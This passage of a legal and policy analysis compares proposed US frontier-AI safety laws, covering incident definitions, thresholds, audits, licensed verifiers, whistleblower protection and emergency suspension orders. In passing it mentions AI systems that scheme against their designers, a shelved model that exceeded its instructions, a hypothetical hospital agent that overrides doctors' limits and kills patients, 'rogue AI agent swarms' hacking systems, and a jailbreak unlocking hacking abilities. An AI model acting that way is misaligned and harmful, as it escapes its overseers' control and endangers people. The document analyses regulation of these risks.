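Cruz's description is even narrower than a framework that four senators proposed in 2024. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Sen. Reed's office, lists biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks but not loss of control, though in 2024 there was less evidence that loss of control was a practical problem. By September 2026, the coalition whose letter ARI published was complaining that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with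 unreleased models. A law limited to biological and nuclear threats would do little to address that complaint. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) does put loss of control and harm to labor markets in one definition. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It defines an "adverse AI incident" as one that involves any of the following, or an attempt at one:

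- loss of control
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government will turn the system into a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming, which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system

The item on labor markets joins civil liberties, competition and labor markets with "and", so read literally, it requires an incident to erode all three at once. Courts don't always read "and" that way. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a list of three items joined by "and" in a sentencing law disqualified defendants who met any one of them. Elsewhere the Hawley-Blumenthal bill treats threats to labor markets and to civil liberties as separate subjects for study, which suggests that its sponsors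 didn't mean to require all three together. Replacing "and" with "or" would remove the ambiguity.

The definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers a system that subverts attempts to shut it down, but also one that "behaves contrary to its instruction" or operates beyond its intended scope. A chatbot that answered in English after its user had asked for French would meet the definition. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it went beyond what people had asked, and that behavior would also qualify.

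This broad definition causes fewer problems than it would in the FRONTIER Act, because an adverse AI incident would not trigger a report or a penalty. The Energy Department would mainly use the definition to decide what to test for. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to set up a program to estimate how likely each advanced system is to cause such incidents. The program would include classified testing, attempts to defeat models' safeguards, and recommendations for containing dangerous systems.

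The bill would require developers to take part and, on request, to hand over a model's code, training data, weights and details of its training. Nobody could release an advanced system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't set a minimum test result for release, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that did badly on every test.

The department would also have 360 days to recommend to Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and would have to update the plan every year. The plan would have to assess whether AI systems threaten competition, including in labor markets. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, potentially including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

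*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Their letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and systems, and did not rely on the bill's language on labor markets.

### Three cases

Suppose a terrorist group uses a model's unpublished advice to grow a pathogen and kills 60 people in one release. In a second case, an AI agent that manages hospital drug orders overrides the limits doctors set and kills 60 patients over a year, five at each of twelve hospitals. In a third, employers across the country buy AI systems and lay off 500,000 workers who earned $60,000 each, or $30 billion a year in total.

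| Case | FRONTIER Act | June draft | Cruz's description | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack kills 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve incidents kill five each | No, but each is probably reportable | Probably | No | Yes |
| 500,000 layoffs | No | No | No | Doubtful |

Every wording covers the pathogen attack, which is the kind of event the drafters had in mind, but some might not cover a slightly different case. If the group had used a nerve agent, the attack would fall outside Cruz's description. If it had found the same instructions in a journal, the FRONTIER Act's exclusion for public information would probably apply. If the killer had been a lone poisoner with a grudge against a neighbor, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's weapons language might not apply, because it refers to adversaries of the United States.

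None of the twelve hospitals has more than 50 victims, so under its single-incident condition the FRONTIER Act would not count the danger as a catastrophic risk unless a court treated the whole year as one incident. The June draft would probably allow the deaths to be added together. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would probably still have to report the deaths at the first hospital as a loss of control, which might save patients at the other eleven. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no minimum death toll, so it covers each incident separately.

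The layoffs cost thirty times the FRONTIER Act's property threshold in a single year, but they do not meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, for three reasons. First, wages that a worker has not yet earned are not ordinarily property, and most American employees have no legal right to keep their jobs. Second, the losses come from thousands of decisions rather than one incident. Third, the model has not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. Even if Congress redefined property to include lost wages, the layoffs would still fall outside the definition for the other two reasons.

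By contrast, a cyberattack that destroyed $1.2 billion of factory equipment and put the same 500,000 people out of work for a month would qualify if a model had carried it out unsupervised. It would qualify only because of the equipment, since the lost wages would not count.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to covering the layoffs, but a court would have to read "and" as "or" and accept a national hiring trend as an "incident". Even then, the workers would get a government study but no money or notice. A laboratory test can show how much of an accountant's work a model can do, but not how many accountants employers will dismiss.

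The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the June draft's rules on layoff notices under a title on the workforce and its rules on catastrophic risk under a title on frontier models. Separating them seems the better way to draft a law that covers both, because neither definition has to be broadened to cover the other subject.

### Which companies the bills cover

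The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into levels by how much computing power they used to train a model, and then by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers at each level also have the duties of the levels below it.

| Developer | Computing power | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum | Release reports and incident reports |
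| Large frontier | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework and yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a level. The revenue test of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, so for most serious developers the $1 billion spending test will be harder to meet. But a laboratory that had spent $3 billion of investors' money and had no revenue would stay at the lowest level, however capable its model was.

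The June draft set its thresholds by revenue alone. A company needed more than $50 million in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A laboratory with no sales would not have been covered. The FRONTIER Act is stricter for such a company but more lenient for some established ones. For example, a developer with steady revenue of $600 million a year would have needed a licensed verifier under the June draft, but the FRONTIER Act would not require one because the developer's three-year revenue of $1.8 billion would be too low.

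Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. California's law also uses 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry about a "regulatory cliff", where companies limit their training runs or restructure to avoid the rules. The FRONTIER Act measures revenue over 36 months, which makes it harder to avoid the law by delaying a few sales. It also counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, so that a company can't stay below the threshold simply by splitting itself up. But its definition of "affiliate" seems to contain a mistake. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

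The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 operations for use in commerce, regardless of their revenue or spending. A small company that substantially modified a frontier model would therefore face the same minimum fine of $1 million a day as Google.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could use regulation to raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

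This one-way power has a reasonable purpose. It would let the under secretary keep smaller companies outside the law's coverage as computing gets cheaper, which would address Sacks's objection to Anthropic's draft. Companies might also trust the law more if an agency couldn't extend its own authority without Congress's approval.

But training also becomes more efficient, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose a model needs 4 × 10^26 operations today to reach dangerous skill in biology, and better methods halve that number every year. After two years a developer would need exactly 10^26, and the bill covers only models above that figure. New developers could then build a model with the same skill without publishing or reporting anything, and the under secretary could do nothing about it. The threshold also counts only the computing used in training, although some models become much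 more capable when they spend longer on a problem.

The bill does not let the under secretary lower the computing threshold, which fits poorly with its own criteria for adjusting it. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the thresholds as calibrated to reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The bill requires the under secretary to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and more efficient algorithms are usually a reason to lower a computing threshold.

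One argument for the computing threshold is that the first model with a dangerous ability will usually be a large one, so the threshold would catch the ability when it first appears, and reports on that model would warn everyone else. This is a good reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should never go down. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow a change in either direction, but only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The June draft would have had CAISI's director recommend changes to key definitions every year from 2028. A better compromise might let the under secretary lower the computing threshold for models that showed a specified dangerous ability in testing, without changing the revenue and spending tests.

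The weakness is clearest in low-compute open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models of the time but took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would not cover a model trained with so little compute, whatever its capabilities.

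Larger open-weight models would be partly covered. Releasing a model's weights counts as deployment, so an American developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model. But a company that gives its models away may earn little from them. If it had spent $2 billion and taken in only $30 million over three years, it would not need a safety framework or an audit. The bill's wording could also cover a foreign developer that operates in "interstate or foreign commerce", but it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

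The bill also leaves unclear whether someone who modifies a downloaded model becomes a frontier developer. Its computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a hobbyist who spent $500 removing the safeguards from a frontier model would become a frontier developer, because the total would exceed 10^26. On another, only the hobbyist's own computing would count, and nobody would be responsible under the bill for the altered model.

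## Safety plans, incident reports and independent audits

Most of the duties in the FRONTIER Act come from three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The three share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights.

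Only California's law is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law more closely but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

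Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that this goes significantly beyond the other two laws. DLA Piper (2026) found the three otherwise very similar in scope and substance. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the duty to have a framework also starts then. Congress is therefore considering compulsory audits before any state has tried them on a frontier developer.

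There has been little enforcement. The New York and Illinois requirements do not yet apply, and no fine under California's SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Disputes over whether a company followed its own plan are likely to depend on what the company meant by it.

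### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July House text would give a large frontier developer a year from enactment to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework would have to explain how the company decides when a model's abilities have become dangerous and how it tests for them. It would also have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year.

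A company that broke its own framework could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, which is about 18% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $2 billion and less than 1% for one that takes in $40 billion. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive incident reports.

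However, companies could change their frameworks, and would have 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. Suppose a company had promised not to release any model that failed a certain biology test, and its newest model failed. It could delete the promise, release the model the same day and publish its justification a month later, as long as the new framework still met the federal minimum. Congress could prevent this by requiring notice before a change takes effect.

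Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. The report would cover the model's intended uses, the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments, and how much outsiders took part in them. A developer could redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it would have to send the under secretary a complete copy. The June draft required the developer only to keep the redacted material for five years.

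These public reports cover only released models, so OpenAI would probably not have had to publish one on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved. For models that employees use internally, large developers would instead send the under secretary a confidential summary of catastrophic risks, usually every three months.

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in the June draft. The reporting period would also start sooner, once a developer had facts to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, rather than when it "discovers" the incident. Suppose a security team sees signs on a Monday that someone has copied a model's weights, and confirms the theft on Friday. If Monday's signs were enough to support a reasonable belief, the FRONTIER Act would require a report by Thursday. Under the June draft, if discovery meant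 Friday's confirmation, the report could arrive 19 days after the first signs. The shorter deadline will produce some false alarms, but developers could amend their reports.

The under secretary would have to review every incident report from a developer. From 2028, Congress would receive a yearly summary without company names, so the public might never learn which developer lost control of a model.

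Each large developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would get access to staff, records and systems. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

Each very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that this requirement would apply to roughly five companies. The yearly auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while the IVO would judge whether those promises were good enough to control the risk.

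The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the company and the under secretary at the same time so that the company couldn't soften them first. The company would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommended fixes, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

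This system would take a long time to start. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the under secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO with room for a client got its license in April 2028, the largest developers would have until April 2029 to retain an IVO, and the first reports might not arrive until October 2029. The June draft gave developers only a year from enactment to retain one, so they might have had to hire licensed verifiers before any existed.

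| | Deadline for incident reports | Outside review | Maximum penalty | Power to write rules | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation | Very limited | Protects staff who handle safety risks |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Some, held by the financial regulator | No protection of its own |
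| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No explicit power | Protection and confidential channels |
| June draft | 15 days | IVO audit and assessment twice a year | $1 million per violation per day | Broad, but expires after three years | Protects employees and contractors |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Yearly audit, plus IVO assessments for the largest firms | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order | Required for frameworks and IVOs | None |

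The Illinois deadline comes from *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026).

### The missing whistleblower section

The June draft, formally the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have barred employers from punishing workers, including former employees and contractors, who reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of federal law on AI. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department hadn't decided the case within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back and twice the lost pay. Employers could not use an arbitration agreement to take these rights away.

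The FRONTIER Act dropped this section. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes all nine sections of the bill, and none of them protects whistleblowers. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could still report incidents confidentially to the under secretary. But if a company worked out which employee had reported it, nothing in the bill would stop it from firing that person.

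This omission weakens the other duties, because employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored its framework or hidden something from an auditor. Restoring the June language would help, but its scope is partly unclear. It protected reports of legal violations and also the kinds of disclosures listed in the federal government's own whistleblower statute, including warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That statute applies to federal employees, so a court might have had to decide whether the draft covered an engineer at a private company who warned that a lawful release might help someone build a pathogen. California covers fewer people, mainly those whose jobs involve safety risks, but it clearly protects warnings about a specific and substantial danger even if nobody has broken the law. Illinois requires confidential reporting channels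 as well as protection, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. A stronger federal section would keep the June draft's coverage of workers and protect warnings about dangers that break no law as plainly as California does. Congress could also address whistleblowing in a separate law, such as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in 2025.

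### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits next year, and the only catastrophe it could cause is a pandemic that kills a million people. US agencies usually count each death as $13 million of harm, so the pandemic would do $13 trillion of harm. Without safeguards, the model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the pandemic during the year. The expected harm is therefore $130 billion, which is more than the benefits, so the model fails. If the developer adds safeguards that cut the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm falls to $13 billion and the model passes.

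The result depends heavily on the probability:

| Chance of the pandemic in a year | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $130 billion | Fails |
| 1 in 500 | $26 billion | Fails |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 billion | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 billion | Passes |

With the dividing line at 1 in 650, two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence if one estimated 1 in 500 and the other 1 in 1,000. Laboratory tests can show that a model helps a novice with a difficult step in growing a virus, but not how many people will try or how many would fail at some other step. The Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a drug, but it has trial results from hundreds or thousands of patients. Even measuring a model's abilities is hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026)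 calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

The standard also allows more danger as a model becomes more useful. If the benefits were $200 billion instead of $20 billion, the model could pass with a 1-in-65 chance each year of killing a million people. Many people would find that unacceptable whatever the benefits, especially since those who died might never have used the model.

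The standard also doesn't require every cheap precaution. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of the pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, preventing $6.5 billion of expected harm. The definition doesn't require the developer to buy it, because the model already passes without it. Negligence law would probably be stricter. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

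The bill also doesn't specify what the benefits should be compared with. If a rival's model could provide $18 billion of the $20 billion in benefits, the new model adds only $2 billion. If only that added benefit counted, the new model would pass only if the chance of a pandemic were below 1 in 6,500.

Some weighing of this kind is still hard to avoid, because a rule that tolerated no catastrophic risk could ban every frontier model, including one that helped researchers find drugs that saved thousands of lives. The under secretary could make the judgment more consistent by using the bill's power to set minimum requirements for assessments. For example, IVOs might have to publish a range of probabilities and show whether their verdict would change across that range. The under secretary could also recommend that Congress add a fixed limit on the chance of the worst outcomes. Nuclear regulators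 use a benchmark of about one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, though they have decades of data on how equipment fails.

### Thin plans that still comply

Requiring companies to follow their own safety plans rewards vague plans. An auditor must record a breach if a company promises 200 hours of expert testing for biological risks and does 150, but may find full compliance if a competitor promises "appropriate" testing and does ten hours. A yearly compliance audit wouldn't fix a cursory framework like xAI's, which Bullock criticized, because the auditor would only check whether the company had followed that framework.

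The FRONTIER Act has two remedies. The first is the under secretary's minimum requirements, which could set a minimum amount of testing. Trahan's office says frameworks must conform to these requirements, but the section that requires publishing a framework doesn't mention them, and the bill's fines are for violating that section. A court would probably read the two provisions together, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

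The second remedy is the IVO, which could find a company's framework too weak even if the company had followed it perfectly. This remedy only helps with the largest developers. A company that had spent $5 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit but no assessment of whether its framework was adequate.

Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change. This flexibility helps when a model can beat a new test within months, but it also makes it easier for verifiers to be lenient. The approach therefore depends on finding verifiers who are both competent and independent.

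### Can enough good verifiers exist?

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress should license private verifiers because adequate tests don't exist yet. It says a market would attract money and talent to a field where a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, now do the strongest independent work. Fathom, which supports independent verification of AI, similarly welcomed the bill's plan for a competitive market.

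The lack of tests is also a reason for caution. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's June critique of a federal proposal, warned that it would take years to build evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control and a pool of certified assessors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary can license an IVO only after finding every part of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. If nobody knows how to do that, a strict under secretary might license no one, so the duty to retain an IVO would never begin, while a lenient one might license firms whose methods don't work.

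There may also be too few people qualified to do the audits. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. They would compete for the same small group of experts with each other and with AI developers, which can usually pay more.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

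Under the July bill, developers would choose their yearly auditors and IVOs, and would presumably pay both. A developer and its auditor could not hold financial interests in each other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the audit's result. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. But even an honest firm that follows these rules wants its clients to hire it again. An IVO that served two of the roughly five largest developers might lose half its income if one of them left.

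However, the under secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified fail to reach acceptable risk levels, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give IVOs good reason to write down every weakness they found. But they would have little to fear from lawsuits, because after a catastrophe victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The June draft had similar protection. Without some immunity, perhaps no firm would take the job, since none could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

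Some of the best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from pollution control. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to industrial plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard than auditors chosen and paid by the plants. The plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than estimates of catastrophic risk.

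The revisions Trahan proposed in November include changes to evaluators' access and assignment. If a public body assigned evaluators, a developer couldn't replace a strict one with a friendlier one. But officials could abuse that power by sending a hostile evaluator to a company that had criticized the president. Random assignment from a licensed pool would reduce both dangers if the pool were large enough.

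According to the Washington Examiner piece, independent evaluators now depend on whatever developers agree to show them. The July bill would give IVOs a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would let companies impose only narrow security rules. But companies could forbid yearly auditors to take notes or copy documents, which would make it harder to defend a critical finding later. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

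### What happens after a bad report

The July bill has clearer consequences for breaking a framework than for having a dangerously weak one. If a yearly auditor finds that a company skipped tests it had promised, the company has broken its duty to comply with its framework and could be fined. If an IVO finds that a company's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate, but that no catastrophe is imminent, the company must reply within 14 days, describing the fixes that it "has taken or intends to take". The bill sets no deadline for making those fixes and no fine for refusing, so a company that replied on time that it planned to do nothing might owe no penalty.

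The company would still face some pressure because it would have to publish a summary of the IVO's findings, which could worry customers and insurers and give evidence to anyone who later sued it. The under secretary could also order another assessment, but if that reached the same conclusion, the company could refuse again.

The penalties for very large developers also seem to contain a drafting mistake. The list of provisions that carry a fine includes the one that lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, which a developer can hardly violate, but omits the next provision, which requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment records for five years. The June draft's list included recordkeeping. Read literally, the July bill would not fine a company for destroying the records behind an IVO's report, although it would fine one for a late reply.

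Correcting the list would be easy. To give the assessments more force, Congress could set a deadline for each recommended fix and require the company to make it unless the company persuaded the under secretary that the fix was unnecessary or that another measure would work as well. Developers could still challenge an IVO's mistakes, but they could no longer ignore its recommendations.

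## Government power to order changes or stop a model

The federal government has already taken frontier models off the market without an AI statute. On June 12, 2026, it directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. An online service doesn't normally know its customers' citizenship, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

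The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The administration considered the jailbreak much more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its evidence.

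The legal basis was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never before used one to deny a product to all foreigners everywhere. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the order stretched laws on transferring sensitive technology to cover the use of a model. Anthropic would have had trouble contesting the order in court, because the 2018 act exempts most of the department's export decisions from the statute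 under which courts normally review agency actions.

The order lasted 18 days. On June 30 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company said it would begin restoring access the next day.

Anthropic objected to the procedure and the evidence, but its statement supported letting officials block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

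### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a licensed verifier.

The secretary could issue an order narrower than a full shutdown. It could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. For example, an order might stop a model from answering the public's questions about virology until its developer repaired a filter, while allowing other uses to continue.

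The process has four stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The developer gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to respond, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request one. The department then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. It must show the developer all the information it relied on, and it bears the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
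3. **Final order.** The secretary must make a written finding, with facts and reasons, while the provisional order is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it repeatedly, but only with a new finding each time.
4. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

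Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on March 1, 2027, and the developer requested a hearing on March 11. The department would have to decide by April 10, and the provisional order would expire by April 15. A final order issued on April 14 would run until July 13. The hearing deadline protects developers because, if the department still hadn't decided by April 15, the provisional order would lapse, and the secretary could not follow it with a final order or issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

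The requirement that a risk be imminent before the secretary can suspend a model is also weaker than it looks. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster is a present risk even if the disaster itself might be years away. On that reading, the secretary could suspend any model with a material catastrophic risk, including one whose benefits a licensed verifier had judged to outweigh that risk. A court might reject the reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a finding that serious harm is likely within a stated period unless the government acts.

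The standard of proof, "adequate evidence", is also low, though the bill doesn't define it. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than showing that something is more likely than not. The secretary can choose the hearing officer. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and judges applying that test don't usually redo an agency's technical work.

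The bill would require a technical assessment before a finding only if the secretary had published relevant methods, so a secretary who published none would never have to do an assessment. The secretary would also have to consult the new under secretary for AI security, the official most likely to have technical staff, but could ignore the advice.

The bill's largest gap is in court review. Courts could hear constitutional claims against a provisional order, but no other challenge until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary let a provisional order run for 45 days and then lapse, the developer might never get ordinary review of it. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so it would have fitted within that period. Anthropic would still have been better off than it was in June, because it could have demanded the evidence and a hearing, and the secretary would have had to send Congress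 a copy of the order within three days. But the public might have seen no more than it did, because the bill requires the secretary to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model's weights could keep using them. An order against an open-weight model would therefore be of little use unless it came before release.

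### The rule against using other federal powers

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken "in whole or in substantial part" for that reason. The clause appears to be a response to the Fable 5 episode, although it might not have prevented that episode.

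The government could avoid the clause by giving another reason. The June letter cited national security authorities, and the suspected danger was that people might use Fable 5 for hacking. If officials had feared attacks causing $50 million of damage, the danger would have fallen far below the bill's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. The clause would not have applied, and the department could have used export controls exactly as it did, so the government would have to follow stricter procedures for a large danger than for a small one.

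Congress could close this gap by extending the clause to any order that withdraws a model from general use because of what the model can do. The clause would then need an exception for ordinary export controls, such as a ban on sending weights to a hostile country's military.

The clause also creates a risk that the power will go unused when it is needed, because only one official holds it. If the secretary thought the danger was exaggerated and refused to act, no other agency could step in on these grounds. The president could dismiss the secretary, but that would help only if the president took the danger more seriously.

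### Who has to go to court

Senators took a different approach in September, when Majority Leader John Thune negotiated with Cruz and Klobuchar over a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reported that the bill would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have when the talks stalled.

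A duty of care would cover some conduct that the House bill might miss. A developer could follow every line of a vague safety framework and still breach the duty by failing to do what a careful developer would have done. But no one knows in advance what a court will consider careful enough, especially in a field with so few accidents to learn from. Courts also tend to apply such duties after someone has been hurt, which may be why the negotiators paired theirs with a power to block.

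Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by first showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

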